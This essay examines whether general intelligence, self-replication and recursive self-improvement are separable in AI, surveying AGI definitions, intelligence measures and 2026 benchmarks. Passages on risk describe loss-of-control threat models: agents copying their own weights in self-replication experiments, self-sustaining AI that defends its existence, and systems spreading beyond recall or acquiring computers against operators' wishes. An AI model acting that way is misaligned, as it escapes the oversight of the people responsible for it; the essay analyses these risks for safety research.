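# Are general intelligence, self-replication and self-improvement separable capabilities in AI?

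## What would it mean for these capabilities to be separable?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often attribute general intelligence, self-replication and recursive self-improvement to a single future machine. General intelligence is the ability to perform well across a very wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Self-replication means producing a separate, working copy of oneself that could make further copies. Self-improvement is a lasting change that a system makes to itself or its successor that raises its performance. It is recursive when each gain also raises the capacity to make further gains. Many accounts add adaptivity, the ability of a system to change how it works in response to new conditions without a person reconfiguring it. A machine with all of these abilities would be formidable, but it is less obvious that a machine with one of them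 must have the rest or will soon get them.

People have long treated these abilities as one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the habit to I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines. A much-cited later example is the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles with more than 5,700 signatures. The list came out of a conference for AI researchers that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, held at Asilomar in California and described in its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to "recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity". This wording separates the two abilities and seems to link self-improvement to quality and self-replication to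 quantity. Yet the principle's heading is "Recursive Self-Improvement", as if replication were a kind of self-improvement, and the text leaves open whether a system needs general intelligence for either.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the Asilomar principles a warning that self-replication and self-improvement together would be enough for AI to outsmart humanity one day. None of the 23 principles contains that claim. The principles list the two capabilities as hazards, while the paper treats them as jointly producing a third thing, superior intelligence.

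### Models, weights, scaffolding and agents

Much of the recent evidence comes from large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to take in text and produce more of it. A model's weights are numbers that represent the strengths of the connections in an artificial neural network. Training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the output, and they largely determine how the model responds to a given input. The models that Pan and colleagues tested ranged from under 2 billion to 123 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. The weights are stored in files, and copying a model means copying those files onto a machine powerful enough to run the model.

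On its own, a model only emits text. Scaffolding is the software around it that gives it tools, memory and a loop of planning and action. In Pan and colleagues' scaffolding, the model writes an assessment of the situation, a plan and the next command to run. The software runs the command on a Linux computer and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished. Some authors call scaffolding a harness; *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) lists its parts as tools, context, memory, skills and executable code.

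A model with this kind of scaffolding can work as an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as a system that can make plans to achieve goals, adaptively carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment, all with little or no human oversight.

Whether an agent has replicated itself depends on what counts as the "self". If an agent uses a model hosted on a company's servers and copies only its scaffolding to a new computer, the copy will still need those servers and will stop working when the company shuts them down. Pan and colleagues therefore chose mainly models whose weights anyone can download. They counted a copy as a replica only if it ran separately from the original and had the same functionality.

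The boundary is looser for self-improvement. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to describe a loop in which AI systems contribute to AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and those systems contribute more. In this sense, a model that helps design its successor is part of a self-improving process even if its own weights never change. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* uses a stricter test, which requires a system to modify itself, keep the changes, and use the updated version both for later tasks and for making further modifications.

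A capability is what a system can do when asked, and a propensity is what it tends to do unasked. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate conditions for a loss of human control and adds a third, a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. An agent that has never copied itself may be unable to, or may never have had the instruction, the inclination or the access. Separability concerns capabilities, and the absence of a behaviour is weak evidence that a system lacks the capability for it.

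### Four senses of "separable"

Two abilities can be separable in any of four senses:

- conceptually, if the definition of one does not contain the other;
- existentially, if something has one without the other;
- statistically, if they vary independently across systems, so that a score on one is no guide to a score on the other;
- causally, if having one does not bring the other.

Whether these capabilities are conceptually separable depends partly on how we define general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and divides these into ten broad abilities such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. The ten do not include copying or redesigning oneself. They do include the capacity to keep learning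 new things, and reasoning includes adaptation in the narrow sense of inferring an unstated rule from feedback. By this definition, self-replication and recursive self-improvement are conceptually separable from general intelligence, while adaptivity is at least partly part of it.

Other definitions lead to different conclusions about separability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes AGI as a family of related concepts and includes recursive self-improvement among the common definitions, meaning the automation of all or nearly all AI research and development. That definition makes general intelligence and self-improvement inseparable by stipulation, which is not evidence about how AI systems work. Similarly, autonomous replication and adaptation, a term from safety testing, means copying oneself, obtaining the resources to keep running and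 adjusting to obstacles, all without human help, so no system could have it without being able to self-replicate.

Two capabilities can have different definitions and still always occur together. "Has a heart" and "has kidneys" differ in meaning, yet every healthy vertebrate has both. Existential separability requires an actual system that has one capability without the other. One such system is enough to establish it, and no number of systems with both capabilities can strictly refute it.

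A single exception does not rule out a general correlation, however. Height predicts weight even though some tall people are light. Testing whether these abilities are correlated requires scoring many systems on each one, and the result can depend on which systems are sampled. Even a strong correlation would not show that one ability produces another, since developers who use more computing power in training may raise several abilities at once. One ability may also lead to another only under certain conditions, so a causal claim needs to state those conditions. For example, programming skill might let an agent copy itself only if it can reach a second computer.

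### Why the evidence should run in both directions

Many people can lift 20 kilograms but not 50. This doesn't show that the two lifts depend on separate abilities, because a single quantity, strength, explains the result. More generally, suppose a system has ability A whenever some underlying quantity *s* exceeds a threshold *a*, and ability B whenever *s* exceeds a higher threshold *b*. Systems with *s* between *a* and *b* will then have A without B, but no system can have B without A. Finding a system with B alone would therefore count against a single scale, while finding any number of systems with A alone would not.

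Psychologists faced this problem when studying memory. Reisberg's *Double dissociations* distinguishes explicit memory, which is conscious recollection, from implicit memory, which shows in behaviour without conscious recollection. Researchers knew of influences, such as brain damage, that affected explicit memory but not implicit memory. This could just mean that explicit memories are more fragile. To rule that out, researchers also needed to find something that affected implicit memory but not explicit memory. Psychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

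Even a double dissociation supports separate abilities only as the best available explanation, and AI agents can fail tests for more mundane reasons. An agent may fail a copying test because the testers gave it too little disk space, or fail a reasoning test because its scaffolding cut off its answers. General intelligence, self-replication and recursive self-improvement form three pairs, and a double dissociation for each pair requires one case of the first capability without the second and one of the second without the first.

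### The human case

Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence. Humans cannot copy their own minds or redesign their own brains, so they are the natural first test of whether general intelligence can exist without self-replication and self-improvement.

General intelligence is easy to separate conceptually from self-replication and self-improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard for AGI, and Genewein and colleagues set it at roughly the level of a median human. Such definitions can't require the ability to copy one's own mind or redesign one's own brain, because the humans they use as the standard can't do either.

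The capabilities also seem clearly separable in the existential sense, since people have general intelligence without the other two, but both absences need qualifying. People have children, but a child inherits a mixture of two parents' genes and none of their memories, whereas copying an AI system can reproduce both its code and its accumulated memory, as Genewein and colleagues point out. Self-improvement is harder to rule out, because anyone who learns to read has made a lasting improvement to themselves. Humanity as a whole has also built up textbooks, tools and sciences, each of which helped in making the next. Genewein and colleagues treat this cultural evolution, together with the division of labour, as the human counterpart of recursive improvement in AI. It is therefore safe to say that one person with one brain lacks recursive self-improvement, but doubtful that the species does.

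The human case also shows only that intelligence can exist without mind-copying. The usual candidates for copying without intelligence are the self-reproducing automata designed by the mathematician John von Neumann.

Data on humans can't show whether these capabilities are separable in the statistical sense, because abilities can only be correlated if they vary. A correlation is the covariance of two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Everybody scores zero at copying their own mind, so the standard deviation of that score is zero and its correlation with any other score is undefined.

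People will disagree about whether these capabilities are separable in the causal sense. Humans have general intelligence but have never been able to copy a mind, so intelligence alone is not sufficient for that. But the obstacle may lie in the brain and have little to do with intelligence. Genewein and colleagues stress that the same AI can run on any sufficiently powerful computer, that its program and memory state can be copied perfectly, and that AI systems have rapid, fine-grained access to their own design. A general intelligence with those advantages might quickly gain the power to copy a mind. The human example is therefore good evidence against the claim that self-replication is part of intelligence as such, but weak evidence against the claim that intelligent software would soon acquire it. The same facts also support separability in the other direction, because if software is easy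 to copy, a system may not need much intelligence to do it.

### Why the answer matters for risk

If the abilities are separable, a danger could arrive before general intelligence, or without it. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this by defining AGI, Self-Sustaining AI and Recursive AI separately. Self-Sustaining AI could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Recursive AI could carry out the entire cycle of AI research and development and produce markedly better systems without human input. They write that such types "can arrive before or after AGI", a claim about possibility that they support more with definitions than with evidence. Bengio and colleagues likewise list autonomous replication and adaptation as one of seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, separate from deception and persuasion.

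Each sense of separability matters for a different practical reason. If a system can replicate without being generally intelligent, it might spread too widely to be recalled while still scoring low on tests of general intelligence. If the abilities are statistically correlated, developers could use those scores as a partial warning of the other abilities and run fewer tests. If general intelligence brings self-replication as soon as a system has access to suitable computers, a general system may never have copied itself because its permissions prevented it, and it could start if they changed.

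Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that control can fail without AI surpassing humans in every cognitive domain, because more limited systems can be hard to govern when people deploy them at large scale or connect them to consequential decisions. They also argue that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the remaining steps. Showing that an agent can copy itself would be a serious finding, but it would leave open whether the agent could obtain computers against its operators' wishes, improve its own design, or outthink anyone.

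## How do researchers define and measure general intelligence?

Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over almost any work that would otherwise need a human mind. In a 2007 book, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin defined it as AI with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve ones it knew nothing about when it was built. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes both definitions. Neither includes the ability of a system to copy itself or improve its own design. "Self-understanding" comes closest, but a system could understand its own workings without being able to change them.

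### Universal intelligence

Verbal definitions like these give no way to score a system. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to supply one by condensing psychologists' definitions of intelligence into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turning that into a formula.

In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible. Since each environment can pay out for something different, almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this form. The agent's score is

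Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
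- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are unequal because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. When asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a more complex polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

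Suppose only three environments exist. In the first, the agent can press "up" or "down", and pressing "up" earns a reward of 1/2 in round one, 1/4 in round two, 1/8 in round three and so on. The second gives the same rewards for pressing a different button from last time, and starts as if the agent had just pressed "down". The third is chess, with a reward of 1 for winning. Suppose also that the shortest programs for these environments are 3, 5 and 20 bits long, although a real chess program would be much longer.

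The first of three agents presses buttons at random and loses at chess. The second is a chess machine that always wins at chess, but its outputs are unrelated to the buttons, so it does no better than chance with them. The third is a simple learner that presses "up" twice and then continues with whatever has been earning payments. It never misses a payment in the first environment, and in the second it misses only the payment of 1/4 in round two.

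| Agent | "Up" pays (weight 1/8) | Switching pays (weight 1/32) | Chess (weight about 1/1,000,000) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random presser | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.078125 |
| Chess machine | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.078126 |
| Simple learner | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 0.148438 |

The learner's score is 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 3/4. Playing chess perfectly adds less than a millionth to the chess machine's score. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic learning program.

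Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Finding K(μ) requires ruling out every program shorter than the best one found, but some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify which. A practical test could only sample the environments, for instance by generating programs at random. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, and Legg and Hutter concede that using a different language can change which of two agents scores higher.

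The weighting is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The choice of weights can greatly affect the result. In the toy case, the chess machine would come first by a wide margin if chess had a weight of 1/4.

Copying and self-improvement appear nowhere in the formula. An agent in this framework is a fixed rule, and none of its actions can change that rule. The simple learner changes its behaviour, but its rule stays the same throughout: press up twice, then do whatever earns reward. Copying could enter only as one task among infinitely many, in environments that reward it. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI in its original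 form cannot consider itself part of its environment, because the framework contains only computable environments and AIXI is not computable. The most intelligent agent under this definition therefore cannot represent itself, let alone copy or redesign itself. This separates general intelligence from the other two capabilities about as cleanly as possible in concept, but only for an agent that nobody can build.

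### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) compares AI systems with people and rates them on two dimensions, performance (how well a system does a task) and generality (how many tasks it does that well). The lowest level of AGI is "Emerging". A "Competent" general system must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example of a "Virtuoso" narrow system and report that the AI systems of about 2024 were only "Emerging AGI" on this scale.

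Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it works, and do not require it to have a body. The tasks they consider include learning new skills, but not the system copying or redesigning itself. They treat autonomy, meaning how far people let the system act alone, as a separate deployment choice, so a system could reach the top level of capability while a person approves its every action.

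According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme makes generality all or nothing, and they propose five grades of it instead. This matters for separability because, with only "narrow" and "general" as categories, researchers can ask whether self-replication needs general intelligence but not how much it needs.

### Scoring models against a well-educated adult

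Of the researchers covered here, only Hendrycks and colleagues have given actual models a total score. Their definition of AGI does not include the ability to copy or redesign oneself. They took their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points and divides into narrower ones. Common sense, for example, is worth 2 points. A model earns both points if, without search tools, it exceeds 85% on a test of everyday physical reasoning and 80% on a test of commonsense morality, and otherwise earns none.

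| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two OpenAI models on the project's website. Much stronger models have come out since those two, so the 57% score reflects the state of AI in 2025.

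The total score has drawn criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions can be generally intelligent, whatever its other scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores, would give both models zero because each scored zero on at least one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism and recommend reporting the whole profile. They also warn that developers can hide a weakness, for instance by giving a model very long documents to make up for its lack of lasting memory. GPT-5's only zero is in the ability closest to adaptivity, so on this evidence a model can gain a good deal of general intelligence without gaining that part of it.

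*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that definitions based on human psychological tests also leave out autonomous agency. This definition does not state whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind do not give a single overall score. They list ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and propose ranking a system on each against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The list again omits self-replication and self-improvement. Metacognition comes closest, but it covers only monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. They would test a system together with its built-in tools, and they acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the scaffolding around it. This blurs the line between intelligence and self-improvement,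 because an agent that wrote itself better scaffolding would count as more intelligent even though its weights had not changed.

### Definitions that include self-improvement

A few schemes include self-improvement in their levels of general intelligence. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) ranks systems from level 0 to level 4, which is full AGI. Level 2, "Self-Improving AI", requires, among other things, that a system's capability relative to its resources keep rising for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. Level 3, "Baby AGI", requires gains above a set rate in several domains. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar scale and defines its AGI level by sustained, autonomous self-improvement across varied tests. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) is less explicit. It describes the second of its three levels as one that people must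 still help to create, which suggests that the third could be created without human help.

The first two of these standards require self-improvement by definition, so a model that equalled a professional at every task but never improved itself would not count as AGI. The Kardashev-style scale still allows self-improvement without general intelligence, because a system can reach level 2 by improving in a single domain, well before it is general.

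### AGI and superintelligence at Google DeepMind

Genewein and colleagues use Legg and Hutter's measure and treat intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at the upper end. They set AGI at the level of the median human, which corresponds to the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much further along the continuum and must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually every task people care about. This excludes systems like AlphaGo that are superhuman in only one domain.

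For scale, they compare an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using the technology of 2010. The ASI would reliably do better, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited technology could in principle pass any test by building an ASI to do the work.

Neither copying nor self-improvement is part of these definitions. Genewein and colleagues list perfect copying as one of several advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, and recursive improvement as one of four routes from AGI to ASI. They also allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances running in parallel. Its operators can start those instances, so a system could be superintelligent because of replication without being able to replicate itself.

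### Where models stand in late 2026

Genewein and colleagues write that by late 2026, AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them with proofs that a computer can check, and had translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The researchers still describe current models as "not yet general enough" for AGI, citing weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

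*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three close variants. The researchers ran 18 models on every prompt six times. They estimated how often a single answer is right and how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four prompts in a family four times.

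The five best models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. On the stricter measure they averaged 86%, ranging from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 81% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in ninth place, fell from 93% to 74%. A model that failed one prompt was only slightly more likely to fail the variants, and when a leading model failed a family, it usually failed only one prompt, so the models usually had the skill but did not apply it every time.

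Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had already failed during development, so the results don't show how often models fail at ordinary tasks. One person got 91% of the original prompts right, fewer than the best models did, and the human volunteers didn't have to give 16 correct answers in a row.

Categories of prompts that were hard for people tended to be easy for models, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 categories. In the broader categories, humans were most accurate on visual prompts (84%) and least accurate on mathematical ones (76%), while models scored 83% on visual prompts and 98% on mathematical ones. The two groups answered partly different prompts, so the order of the categories can be compared but the percentages cannot. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a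 set of 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

Whether inconsistency counts against general intelligence depends on the definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a definition by the psychologist Gary Marcus that requires reliability comparable to a human's. Most of the other definitions have no such requirement. Reliability matters for self-replication, which takes many steps. An agent with an independent 98% chance of success at each step would complete 50 steps without an error only about 36% of the time, so it would have to notice and recover from its mistakes.

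### Is general intelligence one thing?

Some researchers doubt that there is a single general ability to measure. Legg and Hutter quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who held that intelligence is "a composite of several functions". They also quote Arthur Jensen, a psychologist who instead called it a general factor that runs through every kind of performance. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many different tests. Psychologists find one in humans, and other researchers have since looked for one in AI models.

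Sceptics can also argue from first principles that every possible mind is good at some problems and bad at others. Suppose someone publishes only a scrambled version of a long random password, and no known method can reverse the scrambling. A trivial program with the password stored inside it will output the answer at once, while a superintelligence may never find it. On this view, systems differ only along a continuum from fewer skills to more, and "general intelligence" is a name for having a lot of them. The uneven abilities of current models fit this view well.

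The usual reply is that intelligence can be general without being perfectly so. Humans did not evolve instincts for doing calculus or building skyscrapers and space probes, yet they surpass chimpanzees at all three. These skills probably draw on some shared abilities that humans have and chimpanzees lack or have less of, since it would be a strange coincidence if each had arisen separately. This comparison is also better evidence for general intelligence than the human general factor, which describes differences between people and explains little about what makes people in general so versatile.

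I find no flaw in that reply as far as it goes, but it doesn't settle how much the skills share.

Language and culture also separate humans from chimpanzees, and a person raised without either would not invent calculus. How much the skills required for two tasks overlap also depends on the tasks. Anyone who can drive a blue car can drive a red one, but AlphaGo mastered Go without being able to do anything else.

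Legg and Hutter's measure is compatible with either side of this dispute. They regard intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, and a single number can sum up unrelated skills, as a decathlete's total score does. François Chollet's alternative, which measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, fits better with the idea of a shared ability.

The two views lead to different expectations about separability. If a shared ability accounts for most of a system's performance across tasks, a sufficiently general system with the necessary access could both copy itself, which is a problem in system administration, and improve itself, which is a problem in AI research. A specialised program might still copy itself without general intelligence, much as AlphaGo plays Go without it.

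If skills are largely independent, a high average score is weak evidence of self-replication or self-improvement. A model could prove new theorems and still fail to set up a server, or the reverse, so evaluators would have to test for both capabilities directly. Kelly and colleagues often found models strong where people are weak, so guessing from human experience would be risky whether or not skills are independent.

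## Is adaptivity distinct from general intelligence, and do current models have it?

Most definitions of general intelligence leave out self-replication and self-improvement, but adaptivity is harder to separate from general intelligence. A system that performs well on unfamiliar tasks has to respond to what is unfamiliar about them, which looks like adaptation. Whether the two are distinct depends on what changes inside the system and how long the change lasts.

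### Five processes that people call adaptation

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold, but it is not adaptive in the sense used here because its rule never changes. The other processes in the table do change how a system works, though the changes last for very different lengths of time.

| Process | Example | What persists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting by a fixed rule | A thermostat switches on at 18°C | Nothing new |
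| Learning within a prompt | A model works out a pattern from three examples and applies it to a fourth | Nothing, once the conversation is gone |
| Writing to an external memory | An agent saves a note that a database stores prices in cents | The note, as long as the scaffolding keeps showing it to the model |
| Updating weights | A spam filter retrains on messages that users flagged | New weights, sometimes at the cost of older skills |
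| Changing one's own structure or learning method | An agent rewrites the procedure that decides which notes to keep | The new procedure, which affects all later learning |

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, covers the lasting kinds of change with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything the scaffolding saves outside the weights, e for the experience available to learn from, and U for the procedure that turns experience into changes. The subscript n counts the updates. An agent that only takes notes changes s but not θ, while a spam filter that retrains changes θ. An agent that revises how it learns changes U, and recursive self-improvement requires changing U. Learning within a prompt doesn't change θ, and it changes s only if the agent saves what it learned.

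Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, so conversations with users don't change them. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on a new task can overwrite what it learned from earlier ones. Researchers showed this in 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam*. Later methods, such as mixing old examples into the new training, reduce the forgetting but don't eliminate it. Another reason is that a frozen model is easier to vouch for, because people use the same model that passed the tests.

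### The view that adaptivity is the core of intelligence

The computer scientist Pei Wang considers a system intelligent to the extent that it can adapt to its environment with too little knowledge and too few resources. By this he means that the system has limited memory and processing speed, works in real time, and is open to tasks and information that its designers did not foresee. Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be useless. Such a system adapts by using past experience to predict what comes next and by dividing its limited time and memory among its tasks.

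A courier in a strange city fits Wang's definition of intelligence because the courier has an incomplete map, keeps getting new orders and has no time to compare every route. A program with a perfect map and unlimited time might find better routes, but it would not be showing intelligence by this definition. Neither would AIXI, which has the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure, because it needs unlimited computing power.

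The AI researcher François Chollet, who proposed his measure in 2019, also puts learning ahead of skill. He argued that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can buy it, either by building in knowledge or by supplying huge amounts of practice. For a single task, and leaving out some weights, the efficiency with which a system acquires skill comes to

skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

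Priors are the part of the solution the system had before it started, and experience is the part that practice supplied. Generalisation difficulty is the part the system could not have got from practice, because the test involves situations that practice did not cover. The full measure averages over many tasks.

Suppose two programs learn the same game equally well, each with a skill of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first began with half the solution built in and got the other half from practice, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.6. The second began with a tenth of the solution and got another fifth from practice, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. A program that met only situations it had already practised would score zero, however well it played, because its generalisation difficulty would be zero.

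If Wang or Chollet is right, general intelligence requires adaptivity by definition, so the two can't be separated. But Chollet's formula doesn't include how long a system keeps a skill. A system that learned a game in ten minutes and forgot it an hour later would get the same score as one that remembered it permanently. So even his definition requires only fast adaptation, not lasting change.

### The view that adaptivity is a separate capability

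*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) takes the opposing view, treating adaptivity as a separate stage between narrow and general intelligence. Kriuk distinguishes adaptivity from both flexibility and generality. People can configure a flexible system for many tasks, whereas an adaptive system configures itself to suit the problem it is facing. It may handle only one type of problem, like an equation solver that picks its own step size and method. A general system can solve a broad class of problems but need not adapt itself to each one. Kriuk considers a very large fixed model that people prompt into many roles to be general but not adaptive.

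Kriuk measures adaptivity by counting hyperparameters, which are the settings that people choose for a system because it does not work them out itself. The first version of the adaptivity index is

α = (1 − h ÷ h_max) × ρ,

where h is the number of settings that people must choose for each new task, h_max is the number for a specialised system tuned by hand, and ρ (rho) is the system's performance as a fraction of that specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings and the system needs 5 and performs 95% as well, the index is (1 − 5/50) × 0.95 = 0.855.

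A second version lists all of a system's settings, scores each from 0 (a person chose it) to 1 (the system chose it to suit the task), and takes a weighted average. Kriuk also wants evaluators to report how performance on new tasks depends on the number of examples and human decisions allowed. A further measure, for changing conditions, tracks how many real changes the system detects, how quickly it responds and how often it raises a false alarm.

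The equation solver shows that a system can be adaptive without being general. However, a fixed model that equalled every specialist and needed no settings would score a perfect 1 on the first index without adjusting to anything. Kriuk's written definition excludes this model by requiring the system to reconfigure itself for each task, but the first index does not measure that. The second index does, but its result depends on which settings the evaluator lists and how much weight each gets.

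The claim that large models are general without being adaptive is weaker. It depends on treating a prompt as a setting, so that the person who writes it does the adapting. That is sometimes fair, as when an engineer spends a week finding the wording that makes a model work. But a prompt can also just state what is wanted, as a customer tells a decorator which wall to paint without doing the painting. Kriuk also objects that a language model facing a problem better suited to a decision tree remains a language model. Its weights do remain those of a language model, but with access to a computer it can write and run a decision tree, as a person would.

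Kriuk's other requirements are harder for current models to meet. An adaptive system should notice by itself when conditions have changed and keep its old skills while gaining new ones.

### ARC-AGI-3 and fast adaptation

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks test how well people and machines handle puzzles they have never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the newest version, a set of small video games released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player is not told the rules or the goal, and has to find out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning and apply what it learns to harder levels.

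The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols so that stored knowledge would help as little as possible. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. So when the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one, though a typical person might not solve them all.

The score rewards learning quickly. For each level, evaluators divide the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, and square the result, up to a cap. If the person took 10 actions, an AI that took 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that took 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

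When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark launched, the best model scored 0.5%, and *ARC-AGI-3* called machines capable of highly efficient, paradigm-shifting adaptation "still well outside our reach". By July, the best verified score was 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another that preserved its reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) gives the December scores in *ARC Prize 2026*.

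| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. At the same "high" reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the provider adapter. Its weights were identical, so the difference came entirely from what it could remember during a game.

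GPT-5.6 Sol is a doubtful example of general ability without adaptivity. It solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but did very badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to the test software. The scores tripled once the company retained the model's reasoning and turned on the condensing of long histories, so at least part of the gap came from the software discarding earlier context.

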